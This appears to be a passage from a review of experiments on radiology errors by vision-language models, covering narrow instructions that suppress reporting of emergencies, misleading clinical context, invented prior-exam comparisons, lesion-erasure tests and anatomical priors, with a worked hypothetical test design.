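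Half of these films came from a group chosen to include tubes and catheters, and the reference standard was the reviewers' judgment, so a finding that the reviewers also missed would not count as an error. A false "no effusion" would count as a sentence error, not an omission. Even so, compared with radiologists, MAIRA-X's main weakness was omitting findings, whereas the models in Seoul stood out more for adding false ones. The balance between the two kinds of error depends on the model and its training, so vision-language models have no single error profile to compare with that of radiologists.

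## Experiments that change the instruction or the clinical history

A model may omit a finding because it didn't detect it or because the instruction didn't ask for it. Counting omissions doesn't distinguish these causes, but giving the model the same case twice, once with a broad instruction and once with a narrow one, can. Other experiments keep the image the same and change the patient's history or earlier reports to test how much the model's answer depends on the image.

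### The inattentional gap

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested whether a narrow instruction makes models omit emergencies that they would otherwise report. For each model and case, the gap is:

gap = R(open) − R(narrow)

R is 1 if the model reports the emergency under the given instruction and 0 if it does not. The average gap includes only cases where R(open) = 1, which excludes emergencies that the model does not report under the open instruction. If a model reports 50 emergencies under the open instruction and only 10 of those 50 under the narrow one, the other 40 are task-induced omissions and the average gap is 0.8.

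The main test used text without images. Shin combined eight descriptions of a lung nodule with eight emergencies, such as free air under the diaphragm, to make 64 radiology scenarios. Four models answered each scenario under three instructions, and two language models judged whether each answer mentioned the emergency.

| Model | "Detailed work-up" of the nodule | Only the nodule, nothing else | All significant findings |
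|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | about 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | about 100% |

The request for a work-up is the most realistic of the narrow instructions, because a doctor might well make it and it does not forbid the model from mentioning anything else. The zeros in the next column show only that the models followed an instruction to leave everything else out.

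The 8 and 9 percent figures are probably too low, because the judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer and would have missed a warning at the end of a long work-up. When Shin repeated the test three weeks later with judges who read the full answers, the two OpenAI models mentioned the emergency in 19 to 20 percent of cases. That is still a large gap, and a test of the requested task would not reveal it, since the same models completed the nodule work-up in about 90 percent of cases.

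Shin also varied the number of questions about the nodule in 24 of the scenarios. With one question, answers averaged 189 characters and almost none mentioned the emergency. With three questions, answers averaged 1,046 characters, and Claude Haiku mentioned the emergency in 88 percent of cases. Shin concludes that the omission depends on how much the model sets out to report. This fits the Claude models better than the OpenAI models, which never mentioned the emergency, regardless of the number of questions.

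Three larger models differed just as much. GPT-5 omitted the emergency in every valid answer to the narrow instructions. However, it often used up its output allowance on reasoning and returned nothing, so the work-up request had only nine usable comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the emergency in at most 9 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83 to 96 percent, in one answer calling it "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore". Shin then told Opus that any mention of other findings would count as a failure, and it still reported the emergency in 96 percent of cases. A model can therefore take on a narrow task without omitting the emergency.

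A second model can also catch what the first omits. GPT-4o mini mentioned none of the emergencies in 24 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reread each scenario alongside the narrow report, looked for omissions, and found all 24 emergencies. It also raised false alerts in three of 24 scenarios that contained no emergency.

### Inserted objects on chest images

In a test closer to the gorilla experiment, Shin pasted a yellow star or a translucent disc onto the lungs in 12 chest images, making 48 versions. The four original models had to count pairs of ribs or, under the open instruction, describe everything they saw. While counting ribs, both OpenAI models missed every star and disc, and the two Claude models reported the star in 50 and 54 percent of images. Under the open instruction, the four models reported the star in 79 to 96 percent.

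The open instruction widened the task and also asked specifically for "anything unexpected or artificial", which may have prompted some false reports. On images without an inserted object, GPT-4o reported one 36 percent of the time under the open instruction and never while counting ribs. The true gap between its detection rates under the two instructions is therefore probably smaller than the raw rates suggest, though Shin's analysis shows that all four models could distinguish images with an object from images without one.

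The set had only 12 images. Two were duplicates, and two others were an anatomical drawing and a photograph of X-ray equipment rather than radiographs. Removing them did not change the direction of the results. The experiment also used a star rather than a sign of disease. In a pilot with unaltered chest films, one model reported an enlarged heart under the open instruction and omitted it while counting ribs, but the judges disagreed and the models refused too often for Shin to calculate a reliable rate.

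The same cause may explain some omissions in other tests, such as GPT-5's incomplete diagnosis of the foot in RadLE and many of the omissions Wang and Li counted in answers to yes-or-no questions.

### Obedience or blindness

One objection is that these models are not blind to anything, since they were told to assess a nodule and did. Shin replies that instructions cause the effect in people too, who overlook the gorilla because they were told to look for something else. In one study Shin cites, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity in the eye when asked whether the patient had melanoma.

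The reply shows that a narrow task can cause omissions in both people and models, but not that the omissions are alike. Nobody told the radiologists in the gorilla experiment not to report a gorilla, and those who missed it did not know it was there. In Shin's main test, the emergency was written out in the model's input, whereas a radiologist who overlooks a breast mass has no text telling her it is there. The text scenarios are therefore good evidence of what models report, but they provide no evidence of what models detect in images. The answer from Claude Opus 4.8 also supports the objection, because it mentioned both the emergency and the restriction it was ignoring. A model that has information about the emergency may still write only about the nodule, and training may influence whether it mentions the emergency.

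Questioning the model afterwards would not settle the matter, though it might with a person, because the model could process the scenario again. Evidence from inside the model would be more useful. In one scan from *Closing the Perception-Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions* (2026), a readout of the model's internal state indicated calcium in the artery walls and medical hardware, but the report included neither and called the main vessels normal. When the model had to write a yes-or-no decision on each finding before the report, both findings appeared. This single example involved no narrow instruction, and the readout also indicated emphysema and a hernia that were not in the reference labels. Still, it shows how a finding can be available inside a model and missing from its report.

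Whatever the mechanism, the pattern resembles inattentional blindness more than satisfaction of search. The nodule was in the scenario under every instruction, yet the models reported about 100 percent of the emergencies when the instruction was open. Changing the task was therefore enough to cause omissions that the first abnormality alone did not cause.

### Adding a true history

Three of Kim and Mansfield's error types concern information from outside the image: history, prior examination and satisfaction of report. Researchers can look for similar errors in models by adding or falsifying this information.

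*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* describes what happened when seven models received a true history. They interpreted 180 images, divided equally between radiographs, CT and MRI, once without context and once with the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The history raised diagnostic accuracy from 10.6 to 24.0 percent and reduced the share of answers with a fabricated finding from 81.4 to 67.4 percent. (The paper gives the overall hallucination rate without context as 83.5 percent, but its own counts yield 81.4.)

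The history may have helped the models interpret the images, or it may have let them guess the diagnosis without using the images. The models' explanations often cited the patient's symptoms or age but no specific feature of the image. Some of the improvement may also have come from other differences between the prompts, since only the one with the history named the type of image and requested the finding that supported the diagnosis. The models were available in early 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

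A text-only condition can help distinguish between the two explanations. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) used 945 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with five possible answers. Many of the pictures showed skin conditions and other visible signs, not scans. GPT-4V Turbo answered 37 percent correctly from the image alone, 48 percent from the text alone and 63 percent from both. The text helped the model more than the image did, but adding the image to the text still improved its accuracy. Human respondents, who averaged 49 percent, did no better on questions with longer text.

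### Misleading histories and reports

Buckley and colleagues then added false information to the 348 quizzes that GPT-4V Turbo had answered correctly from the image alone. When a fictional colleague suggested a wrong diagnosis, accuracy fell from 100 to 27 percent, and the model chose the colleague's answer 68 percent of the time. With an invented patient history that pointed to another disease, accuracy fell to 6.8 percent. Some of the 348 correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which the model might not have repeated even without the false text, but luck cannot explain why it so often chose the answer that the text suggested.

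Newer models are also easy to mislead. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, gave eight models 1,000 chest films with clinical text and asked whether each film was normal. They then replaced either the text or the film with that of a patient with the opposite label.

| What the model received | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
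| Matching film and text | 83% | 83% |
| Text only | 83% | 83% |
| Film only | 67% | 68% |
| Original film, opposite text | 18% | 17% |
| Opposite film, original text | 82% | 82% |

In the last row, accuracy means agreement with the label of the original patient, whose text the model still had. These results are almost exactly what a reader who ignored the film would get. Such a reader would be right 83 percent of the time with the correct text, and so about 17 percent of the time with text from the opposite group. Both models could still read the films to some extent, since they did better than chance without any text.

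Following the text can be reasonable. GPT-5 gave about five correct answers for every error when it had only the text, and about two for every error when it had only the film. If the two disagree and nothing indicates that the text is false, the text is more likely to be right. But doctors request a reading of the film to get independent evidence, and a model that repeats what is already in the record can have a high accuracy score without providing any.

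Irrelevant text did much less harm to the strongest models. When the prompt included up to five old reports on examinations such as a knee X-ray or a brain MRI, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86 to 84 percent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86 to 85 percent. The medical model MedGemma 1.5's fell from 85 to 71 percent.

The closest test of radiology's context errors is *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026). It asked ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to choose one of 12 labels for each of 240 chest films. It then added either genuine context or misleading context, such as an earlier report that a radiologist had rewritten to suggest a different finding. The analysis covers only films that a model had labeled correctly without context.

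| Added context | Correct answers lost with genuine context | Correct answers lost with misleading context | Share of the misled answers that matched the suggested finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the examination | 31% | 46% | 64% |
| Earlier report | 28% | 61% | 65% |
| Preliminary note on the current film | 13% | 78% | 85% |
| Earlier film | 29% | 36% | 18% |
| Arrow on the current film | 42% | 62% | 17% |

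The models lost some correct answers even when the context was genuine. Without context, they labeled only 8 to 36 percent of the films correctly, and guessing would give about 8 percent, so many of their correct answers were probably luck and easy to lose. Genuine earlier reports may also have described a different finding, because the patient's condition had changed. Compared with genuine context, a misleading earlier film caused few additional losses, a misleading earlier report caused twice as many losses, and a misleading note caused six times as many. Adopting the finding in a false earlier report closely resembles satisfaction of report. But as in the test by Restrepo and colleagues, deferring to a report may be reasonable for a model that reads films this poorly.

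The wording of the instruction makes some difference. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to prefer the image if the context disagreed with it, the share of correct answers lost to misleading notes fell from 77 to 41 percent. Telling the model only that the image was the primary evidence had no clear effect. Restrepo and colleagues also told models to prioritize the image, but this did not help.

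Images can also mislead a model, as text can. *Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) paired 40 real chest films with computer-generated photographs of patients and tested three of the newest models: Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Some photographs showed a sign of the disease on the film, and others showed something similar but unrelated, such as acne instead of chickenpox. The models falsely reported a significant abnormality in 25 to 37.5 percent of the unrelated photographs when they saw the photographs alone, and in 45 to 57.5 percent when they also saw the film. The increase was statistically significant for Claude and GPT-6 but not for Gemini.

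Many of these false findings fitted the disease that the film suggested. GPT-6 correctly described a birthmark when given only the photograph, but called it a bruise when the film suggested an injury. Claude described a patient's pupils as roughly equal, but reported that the right one was smaller when also given a film showing a tumor at the top of the lung, which can cause that sign. Radiologists would call the first error over-calling, because the birthmark was real. The second error is harder to classify. In both cases, the model changed its description of the photograph to fit the film. When the photograph did show a sign of the disease, adding the film reduced omissions, so this tendency can also help.

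None of these experiments gave radiologists the same false context, so it is unclear whether models are easier to mislead than radiologists. Buckley and colleagues mention a patient whose doctors repeatedly overlooked the signs of a spinal cord disorder on an MRI scan because of the written interpretation.

### Invented comparisons with earlier examinations

Models also refer to earlier examinations that they never received, probably because of their training data. *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of a large collection of chest reports, more than 76 percent of which mentioned an earlier examination. The radiologists who wrote "unchanged" had the earlier film, but a model trained on the report without that film learns to write the word anyway, as *Automated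 Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) points out.

Kim and Mansfield's list has no category for invented comparisons, because its "prior examination" type concerns only earlier films that exist. An invented comparison may also replace useful information, since a doctor cannot tell from "heart size is unchanged" whether the heart is enlarged.

Training models to stop mentioning earlier examinations has proved difficult. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) started with a model that mentioned them in 52 percent of its reports. Further training on reports from which GPT-4 had removed most such references did not help. Training on pairs of original and edited reports, with the edited one marked as better, reduced the share to between 21 and 27 percent.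 But in a sample of 33 examinations, experts found a major error in 85 percent of the reports from the version with the lowest share, compared with 64 percent for the original model.

Li and colleagues instead adjusted a model's internal activations while it generated reports, to steer it away from comparative language. This reduced their measure of such language by about a fifth and improved the accuracy of the reported findings. Unsupported comparisons persist in recent systems. In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026), clinicians found them in 8 of 22 cases, though the assessment was small and not formally blinded.

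A vision-language model can still describe change over time incorrectly when it is given the earlier films. In a test from *CheXthought*, MedGemma 1.5 described the change correctly in 59 percent of cases when the films were in the right order and in 24 percent when the order was reversed. A model trained on radiologists' written reasoning was correct in 95 and 87 percent of cases, so not all vision-language models share this weakness.

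## Experiments that change the image

A false history or report can easily override the image, but a model given no misleading text may still base its answer on something other than the lesion. Researchers test for this by changing the image while keeping the question the same.

### Erasing the lesion

In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) removed lesions from images with an inpainting program, which fills a gap in a picture to match its surroundings. They then asked models yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a polyp in this image?" Their main test includes 219 images in which an expert had outlined a lesion: colonoscopy frames, chest films, breast ultrasound images, and CT and MRI scans.

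Inpainting leaves faint traces, so a model might answer "no" only because the image looked altered. Gurram and colleagues therefore made a control version of each image, in which the same program filled a region of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact. A model that relies on the lesion should answer "yes" to the control version and "no" to the erased one. The evidence sensitivity gap (ESG) measures the difference:

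ESG = share of erased images denied − share of control images denied

A model "denies" a lesion if it answers that the finding is absent or refers the case to a human. Based on the published rates, Gemini 4 Argon denied the lesion on about 129 of the 219 erased images (58.9 percent) and 26 of the 219 control images (11.9 percent), so its ESG was 0.589 − 0.119 = 0.470. The highest possible score is 1. A model that always answers "yes" scores 0 (0 − 0), as does one that answers "no" either always or whenever it detects an edit (1 − 1).

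The table shows six of the nine commercial models and a small model that Gurram and colleagues trained. "Lesion images" are the originals and the control versions.

| Model | Lesion images answered correctly | Finding reported on erased images | Finding reported on unedited lesion-free images | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0% | 48.4% | 16.7% | 0.402 |
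| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |
| MedScope-4B (trained on edited images) | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 0.758 |

All nine commercial models reported the finding on 41.1 to 61.6 percent of the erased images. Their accuracy on lesion images did not indicate this, since it varied by less than 6 percentage points.

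When Gurram and colleagues replaced 183 of the lesion images with a plain gray one, none of the nine models reported a finding, and all of them responded with a request for a better image. On the erased versions of the same 183 images, they reported the finding 42 to 57 percent of the time. The question alone therefore did not prompt these answers, and something in the erased images must have, such as the organ, an instrument, the surrounding tissue or remains of the lesion. The models tested by Asadi and colleagues, by contrast, described images that nobody had supplied. The results may differ because Gurram and colleagues explicitly allowed models to request a better image.

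The headline range is somewhat too high, because 105 of the 219 questions asked whether the image showed any abnormality, and "yes" is correct if another one remains after the erasure. On the 114 questions that named a finding, the models reported it in 38 to 54 percent of the images from which it had been erased. Three of the models answered 150 of the cases again with a warning to be cautious, solved examples, their highest reasoning setting or higher resolution. These changes made little difference, and the models still reported 37 to 66 percent of the erased lesions.

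### Whether the lesions were really gone

An inpainting program used to erase a lesion may leave part of it, or indirect signs such as tissue pushed aside by a brain tumor. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist therefore read a sample of images without knowing which had been edited. Of 36 images from the main test in which the finding had been erased, they judged that 16 still showed it and 20 did not.

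The specialists thus reported the finding on 44 percent of these 36 erased images. The nine models did not do much worse, reporting it on about 53 percent on average. But the models were probably not responding only to remains of the lesions, because they reported the finding on 43.3 percent (95 percent confidence interval 32 to 56) of the 20 images on which the specialists did not, compared with 64.6 percent of the other 16.

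Part of that 43 percent is probably ordinary false alarms, because the models also reported a finding on an average of 23.5 percent of unedited lesion-free images. The remaining 20 points or so roughly estimate how often the surroundings of an erased lesion prompted a report. The two sets of images are not closely matched, since some of the lesion-free images show other parts of the body.

Only one specialist judged each type of image, and the gastroenterologist is a co-author of the study. More radiologists are still reading the images and may reject some of the 20. In an earlier round with two trainee physicians, the models reported the finding on 26 percent (interval 10 to 42 percent) of the 10 erased images in which neither trainee saw it. The evidence that models can give the same answer after a lesion is removed is good, but the exact rate is uncertain.

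### A model trained on erased lesions

Gurram and colleagues made MedScope-4B by training Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on original, erased, control and lesion-free images. After this training, the model reported the finding on 9.6 percent of the erased images in the main test, down from 42.0 percent. Its accuracy on lesion images rose from 75.8 to 84.9 percent.

The training changed the language model but not the image encoder, so the encoder's features must already have contained information that distinguished erased images from intact ones. The original model had not used this information. This suggests that at least some of its false reports occurred for that reason, unless the new model had only learned to recognize the edits.

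Several checks suggest that MedScope-4B was not responding mainly to the edits themselves. It denied the lesion on only 14.6 percent of the control images, which had the same kind of edit. An early version of the model denied 4 percent of lesions after an edit elsewhere in the image, 20 percent when half of the lesion was erased and 87 percent when all of it was. But MedScope-4B's ESG fell to 0.66 and 0.64 with two inpainting methods not used in training, so the model was somewhat sensitive to the edits.

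On images from four other datasets, MedScope-4B reported only 8.3 percent of erased lesions, compared with 32 to 42 percent for three commercial models. Its larger problem was its accuracy on images with lesions, which was just 47.6 percent, compared with 63 to 74 percent for the commercial models. It missed the collapsed lung on all 48 films that showed one, probably because the first stage of its training had included only four such images.

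The most realistic test used no edits at all. Gurram and colleagues took 103 pairs of frames from colonoscopy videos, one frame with a polyp and one without from the same patient. They calculated a "natural ESG", the share of polyp-free frames denied minus the share of polyp frames denied:

| Model | Natural ESG on 103 pairs | Natural ESG on 116 pairs from another hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, before training | 0.243 | 0.362 |
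| MedScope-4B | 0.243 | 0.422 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.320 | 0.302 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.447 | 0.466 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.466 | 0.526 |
| MedScope-4B-N, also trained on unedited images | 0.534 | 0.612 |

MedScope-4B had learned to notice when a lesion had been erased, but on the 103 pairs it was no better at finding polyps than the untrained model, and it reported only 36 of the 103 polyps. Adding ordinary images to the training helped, but the resulting model, MedScope-4B-N, was not clearly better than Gemini 4 Argon, and on the four other datasets it reported 22.0 percent of the erased lesions. Some of the "polyp-free" frames may contain polyps, because the first set of videos marks only the polyps that the doctors removed.

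### Swapping and covering chest films

Swapping the whole film for another avoids inpainting. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight open systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most about whether a film showed a particular finding. For the questions about findings, they replaced each film with another patient's, once with the same correct answer and once with the opposite one. A model that always read the films correctly would keep all its answers after the first swap and change all of them after the second.

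| Model | Correct answers changed when the new film has the same label | Correct answers changed when the new film has the opposite label | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 22% | 54% | 31 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 24% | 54% | 30 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 26% | 48% | 23 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 14% | 15% | 1 |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, whatever the film showed. Mistral changed some answers, but about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it was reversed. The other three models used the films, but when the new film made their answers wrong, they still kept about half of those answers.

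The last column equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 100 on the replacement films, which allows a rough comparison with radiologists. Two radiologists answered the same kind of question about 200 films, half of which showed the finding, and were correct on 86 and 82 percent. These results correspond to 72 and 64 points on the same measure, more than twice the values for the best models in the table. The eight systems were correct on 50 to 73 percent of the same 200 films.

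One of the eight systems, a 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, received the questions without any films. It was correct on 55.3 percent of them, more than LLaVA-Med (47.9 percent) or Mistral (46.6 percent). It answered "yes" to most questions about findings, so it scored 91.8 percent on questions about a group of 452 films that all showed the finding asked about. When the questions covered equal numbers of films with and without each finding, it did no better than chance.

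The same weakness can distort comparisons with radiologists. The researchers selected a separate set of 80 films, all showing the finding, based on how four of the models had answered. Three radiologists were correct on 59 to 81 percent of these films, while LLaVA-Med was correct on 100 percent because it always answered "yes".

Lotfinia and colleagues also covered the part of the film that radiologists had marked as evidence for the finding. This changed 18 to 34 percent of the correct answers from the three models that used the films. Covering a corner with a rectangle of the same size changed 3 to 10 percent. When the radiologists read 100 of the films with the marked region covered, one changed 38 percent of his correct answers and the other changed 13 percent of hers. The models changed 21 to 28 percent on those films. Since these rates fall between the two radiologists' rates, the models'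 unchanged answers, which were the majority, may still have depended on the finding.

A partly covered film may still show the finding. The radiologists were told to judge from the rest of the image, and many rectangles left part of the evidence visible. Two radiologists checked 120 of the rectangles, and one thought that only 58 covered the finding's main location, while the other thought that only 47 did. An unchanged answer is therefore weaker evidence of a problem when part of the film is covered than when the film is swapped for one with the opposite label.

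The two patients in a swap differ in more than one finding, so a model may change its answer because the new film lacks a breathing tube, for example, rather than because it lacks fluid around the lung. The models also received smaller images than the radiologists did, 224 pixels on each side rather than 512, and the study included no commercial models.

### Answers from anatomical knowledge

Models can also rely on expectations about normal anatomy instead of evidence from the image. In *Your other Left!*, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) showed four models abdominal CT slices and asked about the relative position of two organs, such as whether the liver was to the right of the stomach. They randomly rotated and flipped the slices so that the models could not infer the correct answer from normal anatomy, and told the models to rely on the image.

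All four models performed at chance level. GPT-4o's answers about left and right matched the image 50.6 percent of the time and standard anatomy 75.7 percent of the time. Wolf and colleagues then placed letters on the organs. GPT-4o's accuracy was about 60 percent when the questions named the organs and more than 85 percent when they used only the letters. GPT-4o could therefore compare positions in an image, but the organ names led it to answer from what it had learned about anatomy.

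Two of the other models did poorly even with dots on a white background, so their errors on CT slices may reflect a general difficulty with position. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody reads upside-down scans in practice. Still, the result suggests that one cause of mislocation may be that a model writes the side where a structure normally lies, whereas a radiologist who writes "left" for "right" has usually made a slip.

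Patients with unusual anatomy provide a natural version of this experiment. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 images of unusual anatomy and 100 matched images of typical anatomy. The unusual cases included extra fingers, fused kidneys, and organs on the opposite side of the body. The models' average accuracy was 71 percent on typical anatomy and 28 percent on unusual anatomy. Three medical students averaged 91 and 83 percent, so the unusual images were only slightly harder for them to read.

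Many of the models' wrong answers would have been correct for typical anatomy. For fused kidneys, they reported two separate kidneys in 96 percent of cases. Larger models were hardly better. In one family, accuracy on unusual anatomy was 25.0 percent for the smallest model and 25.9 percent for the largest, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. Mentioning in the prompt that the anatomy might be unusual helped most of the models tested, but only by 4 to 14 percentage points.

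In Bayesian terms, these models give too much weight to what is probable before anyone looks at the image. This also makes them look accurate on ordinary patients, because "two kidneys" is nearly always the right answer.

### Correct answers that no taxonomy records

A model that reports two kidneys without using the image gives an ungrounded answer, even if the patient has two kidneys and the answer is correct. Kim and Mansfield's list, the RadLE taxonomy and HalluCXR's eight types classify only mistakes, so they have no category for a correct but ungrounded answer. An ungrounded answer counts as an error only when it does not match the patient, and it may then appear as an omission, a fabricated finding or a mislocation.

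A model can use the image and still give an "ungrounded" answer. The commercial models tested by Gurram and colleagues reported a lesion only when given the right kind of image, but they often reported one even when the lesion was absent. A radiologist may also have good reason to use context, but should not report a polyp just because the image looks like one in which polyps are common.

These answers are a problem even when they are correct, because they provide little evidence that a lesion is present. By Bayes' rule, the strength of a "yes" as evidence depends on how much more likely it is when the lesion is present than when it is absent. Gemini 4 Argon answered "yes" on 87.4 percent of lesion images and 9.0 percent of ordinary lesion-free images, a ratio of almost 10 to 1. But it also answered "yes" on 41.1 percent of erased images, and compared with those, the ratio is only about 2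 to 1. When the setting already suggests a lesion, a "yes" therefore adds much less evidence than the model's accuracy implies. This holds even if some erased images still show remains of the lesion, which would make the second ratio too low.

High confidence does not show that a correct answer depended on the marked region either. Lotfinia and colleagues compared correct answers that changed when the region was covered with correct answers that did not. Qwen3-VL's average confidence was 82 percent for the answers that changed and 94 percent for those that stayed the same. The other models that used the films showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

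Expert judgment of causes was no more reliable. Two radiologists tried to identify the likely cause of 22 answers from Gemma 4 and an image classifier, nearly all of them wrong. They chose the same category for only seven, which is barely better than chance (kappa 0.08). The sample is small, but the result supports the view that researchers can identify the cause of a model's error more reliably by changing its input than by reading its answers.

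### Looking for satisfaction of search in models

Testing for satisfaction of search also requires changing the image, so that the same lesion appears with and without a second one. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have done this with a vision-language model. Shin calls the effect of narrow instructions "a deliberately induced satisfaction of search", but those experiments changed the task and kept both abnormalities in every scenario.

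In the closest experiment, from *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to count the Ts in displays that contained one to four Ts among many Ls. If finding one T had made the models miss others, their counts would have been too low. The models were correct on 96.7 and 99.3 percent of the 300 displays, respectively, and neither tended to undercount.

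This result is evidence against a very strong effect, but the task was too easy to reveal a modest one. All the Ts were equally visible, and counting them required the model to keep looking after it found the first. Writing a radiology report has no such requirement, and the second abnormality may be much fainter than the first.

Other results that look like satisfaction of search have simpler explanations. In *Automatic Fine-grained Segmentation-assisted Report Generation* (2025), a report-writing model listed too few abnormalities in 45 percent of cases with one abnormality and 69 percent of cases with more than one. The difference is about what one would expect if finding one abnormality had no effect on finding another, since a model that independently missed each abnormality 45 percent of the time would miss at least one of two in 1 − 0.55² = 70 percent of cases.

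*Deep learning assistance increases the detection sensitivity of radiologists* reports that a neuroradiologist missed 11 additional aneurysms in patients who had more than one. A detection program that was not a vision-language model found eight of them. The study attributes the misses to satisfaction of search, but it could not show whether the neuroradiologist or the program would have found the same aneurysms if each aneurysm had been the only one on the scan.

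### A direct test

Berbaum's paired design, which compares reports of the same lesion with and without a second lesion present, would work for models too. Researchers could erase one lesion from images that show two, as Gurram and colleagues did. The version with both lesions would need a control edit elsewhere, and specialists would have to check that the erased lesion was gone. Researchers could also insert simulated lesions, as Adamo and colleagues did in their virtual mammograms, although a model may respond differently to lesions that look artificial.

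The model would receive each version in a separate conversation, with the same request to report all abnormalities and a length limit that allows a full answer. The two lesions should be ones that radiology reports seldom mention together. Otherwise, writing about one could lead the model to mention the other even if it had not detected it, which would hide any loss in detection.

Suppose researchers run this test on 200 pairs of images and record whether the model reports the lesion that appears in both versions. The following results are invented:

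| | Reported when the second lesion is present | Not reported when the second lesion is present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reported when alone** | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| **Not reported when alone** | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Total** | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The model reports the lesion in 150 of 200 images (75 percent) when it is alone and in 120 (60 percent) when the second lesion is present. The 110 pairs in which it always reports the lesion and the 40 in which it never does say nothing about the effect of the second lesion. Only the other 50 pairs matter. If the second lesion made no difference, these should split about evenly, with 25 in each direction. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split of 40 to 10 departs from that:

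(40 − 10)² / (40 + 10) = 900 / 50 = 18

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time, and a value of 18 or more would occur less than once in 40,000. The estimated loss is 15 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 8 to 22. Counting all 200 pairs, rather than only those in which the model mentioned the second lesion first, avoids the dispute over selection bias in the human experiments.

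The drop from 75 to 60 percent could still mean only that the model had raised its threshold for reporting anything else. To test this, researchers would need two more versions of each image, one with only the second lesion and one with neither. Suppose the model falsely reports the first lesion in 20 percent of the images with neither. If this rate falls to 10 percent when the second lesion is present, the two pairs of detection and false alarm rates lie on nearly the same ROC curve, so the model distinguishes the images as well as before but reports less. If the false alarm rate stays at 20 percent, the model has become worse at detecting the first lesion.

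To help locate the failure, researchers could then start a new conversation, show the model an image whose first lesion it had left out of its report, and ask whether that lesion was present. If the model reliably answered "yes" for such images and "no" for images without the lesion, the image features must have contained the information, and the omission arose when the model wrote its report. The chest CT readouts in *Closing the Perception-Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions* suggest that such omissions can occur.

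Even a clear loss would not show that the model had stopped searching too early, which is what satisfaction of search originally meant. Some models write out their reasoning, and Wick used its length as a rough substitute for search time. GPT-5.5 wrote more as the displays became more crowded, but Claude Opus 4.8 usually wrote almost nothing and still answered correctly, so this measure would not work for every model. A simpler check is to ask "Is there anything else?" after each report, whether the image shows one lesion or two. If the question recovered most of the missing findings only when the second lesion was present, and did not add as many false ones, early stopping would be a plausible explanation.

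## Matching the categories one by one

Given the experiments on models, each of Kim and Mansfield's twelve error types fits as both an outcome and a cause, fits only as an outcome, must be split, or does not apply.

| Type | Verdict for models | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency (over-reading) | Must be split | Over-calls and fabricated findings need separate names, and nobody can test a model for complacency |
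| Faulty reasoning | Outcome only | Models attach wrong diagnoses to real findings, but their written reasoning is weak evidence of why |
| Lack of knowledge | Must be split | A model may fail to recognize a finding, fail to recall what it means, or not have the fact at all |
| Under-reading | Outcome only | Models omit visible findings for several different reasons |
| Poor communication | Must be split | An undelivered report is a fault in the hospital's workflow; a vague or contradictory one is a fault in the draft |
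| Technique | Outcome and cause | No reader can report what the image does not contain |
| Prior examination | Must be split | The model may not have received the earlier film, may have ignored it, or may have invented it |
| History | Outcome and cause | Changing the history changes the answer |
| Location | Outcome only | Models can miss findings at the edge of a scan, but they have no gaze to direct elsewhere |
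| Satisfaction of search | Outcome only | No published test shows that a first finding makes a model miss a second |
| Complication | Does not apply | The model performs no procedures |
| Satisfaction of report | Outcome and cause | Models adopt the finding in a false earlier report |

History, technique and satisfaction of report fit models as causes of error because they refer to something outside the reader: a wrong history, a poor image or a mistaken report. Experimenters can change these inputs and observe whether the model's answer changes. Pesapane and colleagues distinguish two approaches to human error: looking for carelessness, forgetfulness, poor motivation or inattention in the person, and looking at the conditions in which the person works. Names for bad conditions apply to models fairly well, but most names for states of mind do not. Satisfaction of report applies only in part,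 because the experiments show that models depend on the earlier report but do not show that they trust it too much.

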